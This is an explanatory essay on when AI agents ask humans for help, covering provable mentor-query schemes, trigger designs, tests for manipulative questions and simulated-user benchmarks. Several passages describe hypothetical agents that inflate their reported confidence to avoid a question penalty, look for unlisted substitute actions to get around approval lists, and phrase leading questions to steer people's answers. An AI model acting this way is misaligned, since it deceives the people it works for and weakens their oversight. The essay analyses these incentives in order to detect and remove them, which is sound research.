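The proof places every situation on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into sections, each with its own right action, so that a query in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never get a query. The agent guesses wrong in about half of those, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, as the proof allows, the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds safely is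 about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues then show that an agent can do well under three assumptions.

- **The mentor's policy is fixed.** The mentor's response to a situation doesn't depend on how often the agent has asked.
- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** Copying what the mentor did in another situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two. This is called local generalisation.
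- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough for ordinary online learning. (Formally, it has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated a class is.)

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a candidate policy, favouring those that have matched the mentor's past actions, and see which action it recommends.
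2. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor answered a query with that same action.
3. If that situation isn't similar enough, query the mentor and do what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

In some randomly chosen rounds, the algorithm also asks the mentor in order to update the weights on the candidates. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. If L is 1 and the agent makes 50 mistakes, each within 0.001 of a case the mentor has settled, the added risk is at most about 5%.

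As the number of rounds T grows, both the share of rounds with a query and the total added risk go to zero. The speed depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. In the 2024 paper, the number of queries grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), although its bound on the added risk falls slightly more slowly. It also extends the guarantee to agents whose actions have lasting effects and that never get to start again, and shows that such an agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

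The table shows the share of a million rounds that include a query, if we ignore the logarithms and set the constants to 1.

| Features | 2024 rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten features, the 2025 rate would reach 10% only after 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to compute distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. A mentor who answered half a million queries would also be unlikely to keep a fixed policy.

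In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that uses value estimates rather than similarity to decide when to ask for help. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the next action. The mentor also takes over when the agent's best worst-case value is zero.

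Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of a query goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. For any such event, there is a false model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, observations fit this model as well as they fit the truth, so the model keeps its weight relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent includes this model when it computes its worst case, and it either avoids the event or lets the mentor act.

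The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the false model's initial weight. If that weight is 1 in 100,000, keeping this bound to 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. The proofs assume that the agent's models include both the real world and the mentor, and that a simple enough computation can recognise the event. The method is intractable in general, and there is no bound on how many queries it makes in a given time.

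These guarantees don't fit the bowl example well. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action depends on what the agent can observe, but the kitchen looks the same whichever bowl the person wants. If the person chose blue yesterday in an identical kitchen, the algorithm treats today's request as familiar and doesn't ask. It is better suited to learning how to handle a new kind of chore than to finding out what someone wants this time. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to act differently on different occasions, so their setting can include the bowls, but they don't say how soon the robot would ask.

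### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Who writes the question | What the trigger can see | Whether the main agent can affect it | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The designer | The agent's confidence or estimated value | Yes, through that figure | Many when little is at stake |
| Conformal set | The designer, with options from the agent's model | The model's scores | Yes, through the options and scores | Many when the scores are poor |
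| Fixed list | The designer | The proposed action | Yes, by finding an unlisted substitute | Many, because it ignores confidence |
| Separate module | The module or the designer | Whatever the designer supplies, perhaps including the person's mood | Yes, through what the module observes | Few, if its objective counts the burden accurately |
| Imitation | The policy that copies the teacher | What the training examples recorded | Yes, by changing the situation | About as many as the teacher's, often at the wrong moments |
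| Mentor query | Nobody, since the mentor shows an action | Similarity to past cases, or the agent's beliefs | Only through the situations it reaches | Many at first, then fewer |

An agent that can affect what triggers a question may have an incentive to do so. Suppose the 80% rule uses a confidence figure that the robot reports, and each question still lowers the robot's score by 1. Relative to staying silent, a report below 80% scores −1 and a report of at least 80% scores 0, so training will push the robot to report at least 80%. The simplest remedy is to stop subtracting the point for questions that the rule triggers. Both reports then score 0, and the designer can account for the burden on the person when setting the threshold. Taking the confidence figure from a separate model that is rewarded only for accuracy is safer still.

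A list can block certain actions until someone approves them. If the scoring model assumes that people will stay silent even when asked, the robot expects every listed action to stay blocked. This also gives it an incentive to look for an unlisted substitute, such as sliding the bowl along the counter instead of carrying it.

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because it compares policies as though it would always follow them itself. Its plans don't account for future queries, so it has no reason to provoke or prevent them.

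### Who writes the question

One objection to an external trigger is that it only moves the influence problem to the module that writes the questions. If that module has the earlier reward for obeying the answer, plus the small bonus for blue, it will send "The blue one, right?", just as the robot did. The main robot then acts on the misleading answer, although its own objective gives it no reason to mislead anyone.

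In a milder example, *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) designed a policy for a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises. The robot receives a reward of 3 for collecting an object alone, 1 for asking the person to do it, 0 if the person interrupts, and −4 if it fails. The policy treats the person's trust as a hidden state that affects how often they interrupt.

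If nobody interrupts, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3 from acting alone, which is more than the 1 it gets from asking for help. But if a distrustful supervisor lets it proceed only 40% of the time, acting alone is worth 0.92, so asking is better. Mangalindan and colleagues also estimate that asking for help with difficult objects can increase trust, which reduces later interruptions. A policy that plans ahead can therefore gain from asking even when the robot doesn't need help. In their experiment, this policy performed better than one that ignored trust.

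*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) gives the supervisor a second task and plans five trials ahead. When an object is difficult and the supervisor is absorbed in the other task, the policy asks for help if the supervisor's trust is low and acts alone if it is high. The policy is choosing its requests partly for their effect on the supervisor's trust, the kind of incentive that an influence-ignoring objective is meant to remove. This may well still be good teamwork, and the loss of 4 for a failure discourages the robot from seeking trust it doesn't deserve.

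Fixed templates limit what such a module can do. If "Which bowl do you mean?" is the only message available, the module can't get more people to say "blue" by leading them. A designer can also test a handful of templates on people whose wishes are already known, which would be impossible for everything a robot might say. Scoring the module on the person's original wish instead of their answer is likewise practical only with a few templates, because the designer then has to model how people respond to just those sentences. The rest of the robot can still ignore its influence.

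A template with blanks is less restrictive. If a language model supplies the options, as in KnowNo, the system could fill in "Do you mean the ___ or the ___?" and leave out the white bowl or always put the blue one first. The designer can prevent this by taking the options from a separate vision system, putting them in random order and always adding "or something else".

One drawback of templates is that people understand a request better when the robot words it for the scene, as the furniture-assembly experiment found. Templates also don't control timing, so a module that gains from approvals could still send "May I use this?" when people are tired, unless the designer sets the timing too.

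## Testing whether an agent asks well without steering the answer

An assessor can't infer an agent's objective from its questions alone. A robot that asks "Which bowl do you mean?" may need the answer, or it may earn a reward for every question. Each of the four tests below distinguishes these cases by changing one thing about the situation and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Test 1: Plant missing facts

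A test can start with tasks that the agent can complete when it has all the facts, and then remove some of those facts. Trinh and colleagues check every gap this leaves in two ways. Reference models that can't ask must pass the task no more than 5% of the time, which rules out lucky guesses. With the facts restored, at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time, which rules out tasks that are too hard even with full information. Each gap must also have a single right answer that appears nowhere else in the agent's environment.

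The next step is to add facts that sound important but don't change the best action, like the twins that Tang and colleagues identify with their regret measure in Ask2Decide. In the kitchen, the robot should ask which bowl the person wants but not whether they are having soup or cereal.

The next step is to count missed questions and needless ones separately. Trinh and colleagues combine recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, with precision, the share of its questions that target a gap. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so its combined score is only 14.5%. Similar combined scores can come from different faults. On software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30%. Codex resolved fewer gaps (24% against 35%), but 57% of its questions targeted a gap, compared with 26% of Claude's.

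The error counts also need to be weighted by how much each kind of error loses. Suppose the bowl robot gets 50 ambiguous requests and 50 clear ones, and it asks about 30 of the ambiguous ones and 20 of the clear ones. It has missed 20 useful questions and asked 20 needless ones. If it does nothing when it fails to ask, the missed questions lose 20 × 6 = 120 and the needless ones lose 20 × 1 = 20.

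Counting completed tasks would give the agent credit for guessing. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) compares fully specified office tasks with versions that have missing, conflicting or distracting information. On the easier tasks with imperfect information, 22.7% of successful results relied on something the agent hadn't confirmed. The benchmark therefore records which facts the agent obtained and scores confirmed successes separately. It also calculates the smallest set of facts that would determine the right output, because one answer can make another question unnecessary. In failed attempts, each of the nine models requested fewer facts than this on average. An assessor who used only the overall average could miss this, because extra questions in one task cancel out missing ones in another.

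It also helps to record what the agent does when it first meets a gap. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask and wait, ask while continuing, state an assumption and continue, or continue without mentioning the assumption. Stating an assumption at least gives the person a chance to correct it. Among needless questions, *LHAW* (2026) separates repeated questions from those the task description already answers. The second kind can be common. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 53% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned one the user had left out.

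### Test 2: Take away the reason to ask

An agent that asks for information should stop when asking can't provide any. The assessor can test this by supplying the answer before the agent asks, or by making the replies random and letting the agent learn that they are random over a few practice rounds. The table shows what to expect from agents that ask for different reasons.

| Why the robot asks | Answer supplied in advance | Replies known to be random |
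|---|---|---|
| It needs the answer to choose a bowl | stops | stops |
| The request looks vague | stops | keeps asking |
| It earns a reward for every question | keeps asking | keeps asking |
| It earns a reward for every "yes" | keeps asking | keeps asking |

Published results mostly cover the first condition. In Tang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked between 4.3 and 4.7 questions per task when the operator held the facts, and fewer than 0.1 when the operator's first message contained them all. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents asked fewer questions about a shared vocabulary when they could see more of the earlier messages, and each additional level of history cut the rate by slightly more than half. These results are evidence against indiscriminate asking, but an agent that only reacts to vague requests would produce them too. The random replies are needed to detect such an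 agent.

The supplied answer has to be reliable. Suppose the assessor has the person call out a bowl in advance, with the usual 10% error rate. After hearing "blue", the robot would gain only 0.3 from asking again, less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so it should stop. After hearing "white", it would gain 1.7, assuming independent errors, so a good robot would ask again and seem to fail the test. The assessor can avoid this by using a card that always shows the right bowl.

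### Test 3: Randomise the wording

To find out whether the agent's wording steers people, compare it with a neutral question.

1. Before the conversation, have each person write down which bowl they want, where the robot can't see it.
2. Let the robot decide whether to ask and write its question.
3. Before the message goes out, choose at random whether to send it or replace it with "Which bowl do you mean?"
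4. Compare how often people name the blue bowl after each wording.
5. Compare the answers with what people wrote down, then ask them to write down their preference again.

Randomising after the robot has decided to ask ensures that both wordings face the same kinds of situation.

Suppose the robot's wording is the leading question, "The blue one, right?", so 77% of people name the blue bowl instead of 58%. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of conversations needed for each wording is

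n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.77 and 0.58, the top line is about 3.40 and the bottom line is 0.0361, which gives 94.2. The assessor therefore needs about 95 conversations per wording, or 190 in total, each with a different person. Subtler steering is much harder to detect. Telling 63% from 58% would take about 1,500 conversations per wording.

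A difference in answers doesn't prove that the robot is steering people, because its wording may have corrected a mistake. In an earlier example, some people wanted the white bowl but said "blue" because they thought the robot couldn't reach the white one. If the robot's own wording begins "I can reach both", the share who say "blue" falls from 84% to 58%, and the share of answers that match the recorded preferences rises from 64% to 90%. The leading question causes a smaller shift, but it lowers the share that match from 90% to 77%.

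Recorded preferences can also reduce the number of conversations the test needs. Among people who want the white bowl, the leading question raises the share who name the blue one from 10% to 50%. The same formula gives about 20 such people per wording, although it is rough for groups this small. Since 40% of people want the white bowl, finding 20 of them takes about 50 conversations per wording.

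Comparing the first and second written preferences shows whether the robot changed what people want or only what they said. Praise for the blue bowl could make a person want it, and their answer would then honestly report a wish that the robot had produced. But writing a preference down may make people stick to it, so the test could underestimate steering.

### Test 4: Check that the cut is real

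If the robot plans with an explicit scoring model, the assessor can edit that model and watch how the robot's behavior changes. The table shows the changes to expect under three objectives.

| Edit to the scoring model | Ordinary objective | Answers and wishes held fixed | Only wishes held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies become 90% reliable instead of 55% | starts asking | no change | starts asking |
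| Praise makes 90% of people want blue instead of 60% | starts praising the blue bowl | no change | no change |

The robot's behavior could also stay the same because the robot doesn't respond to anything, so the assessor should make another edit that ought to change it. For example, if bringing the wrong bowl lost only 5, a robot that takes silence as its baseline should start bringing the blue bowl without asking, for an expected payoff of 4.

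A trained neural network may have no scoring model that anyone can edit, so the assessor has to change the situation instead and infer the objective from behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that makes this possible. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. The assessor can therefore guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent does something else.

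Ward and colleagues apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in various places, did change course.

By this definition, a robot that stops asking once it has the answer had intended to bring the answer about, whether it is honest or manipulative. To tell the two apart, the assessor can arrange for the person to say "blue" when asked, whatever they want, and let the robot learn this. A robot scored on bringing the bowl the person wants stops asking, because it can no longer learn what they want from the answer. A robot rewarded for bringing whichever bowl the person names, with a bonus for blue, still asks but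 no longer has a reason to prefer the leading question.

Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test identifies the outcomes an agent intends if the agent chooses the best available policy after every change the assessor makes and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best. An agent may also act for several reasons at once. If guaranteeing one outcome doesn't change its behaviour, that outcome wasn't a sufficient reason on its own, but it may still have been part of the reason. Checking every combination of outcomes is impractical.

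Changing the situation can also reveal something to the agent or shift its goals. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or led it to put avoiding harm above being helpful. Someone testing a bowl robot should likewise avoid guaranteeing an answer in a way that also reveals what the person wants.

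Ward and colleagues prove that the chain-of-arrows test for control incentives also applies to intentions, so a correct causal diagram without such a chain rules out an intention to influence people's answers. If there is a chain, the agent may influence the answers either for better information or for direct control, a distinction Everitt and colleagues draw. This ambiguity is another reason to compare the answers with recorded preferences.

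### Signs of failure in the logs

| Failure | What the logs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Silence under doubt | The agent notes a gap and acts anyway, even when a mistake would be very expensive | The objective holds answers fixed, or training rewarded finished work |
| Waiting for an answer it never requested | The agent stays idle, or its plan relies on a reply, but it has sent no message | The baseline includes asking |
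| Questions that suggest their own answer | Questions name one option, and people agree more often than their recorded preferences would predict | The reward depends on the reply |
| More questions, worse replies | Questions per task rise while replies get shorter and match recorded preferences less often | The scoring model leaves out fatigue |

An agent may fail to ask for at least two reasons, and raising the stakes helps to tell them apart. An agent that didn't think asking was worth the trouble should start asking once mistakes become serious enough, but one that treats the human's answers as unaffected by its requests never will. The agent's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the agents act or ask. Some agents acknowledged that the task was missing and proceeded anyway,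 while others proceeded without mentioning it.

### Where simulated users mislead

Most published tests of asking use a language model to play the person, which can make an agent look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to volunteer details early, stay polite and put up with the agent's mistakes. Rarely asking will therefore hurt an agent's results less in simulation than with people.

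The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer, and the success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also found that simulation could understate or overstate success with real users. Real users in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had failed in all five runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of this gap would appear anyway, because tasks that fail five times partly through bad luck tend to do better on any new attempt.

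A simulated user can also invent answers. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed, although the agent had passed the original version of the task without asking. An assessor might wrongly conclude that the agent shouldn't have asked.

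Simulated users are least suitable for the wording test. The one in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark returns a stored answer to any question that targets a gap, so a leading question gets the same answer as a neutral one and no agent can fail the test. A freer simulator can be led, but it may give way more or less often than people do. A more realistic prompt may not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues tried one with GPT-5-mini, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

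Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the ranking holds. That should work for the tests that use planted facts and those that use supplied or random answers. The wording test needs people from the start, and they should resemble the agent's eventual users. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users also matched the second group less closely.
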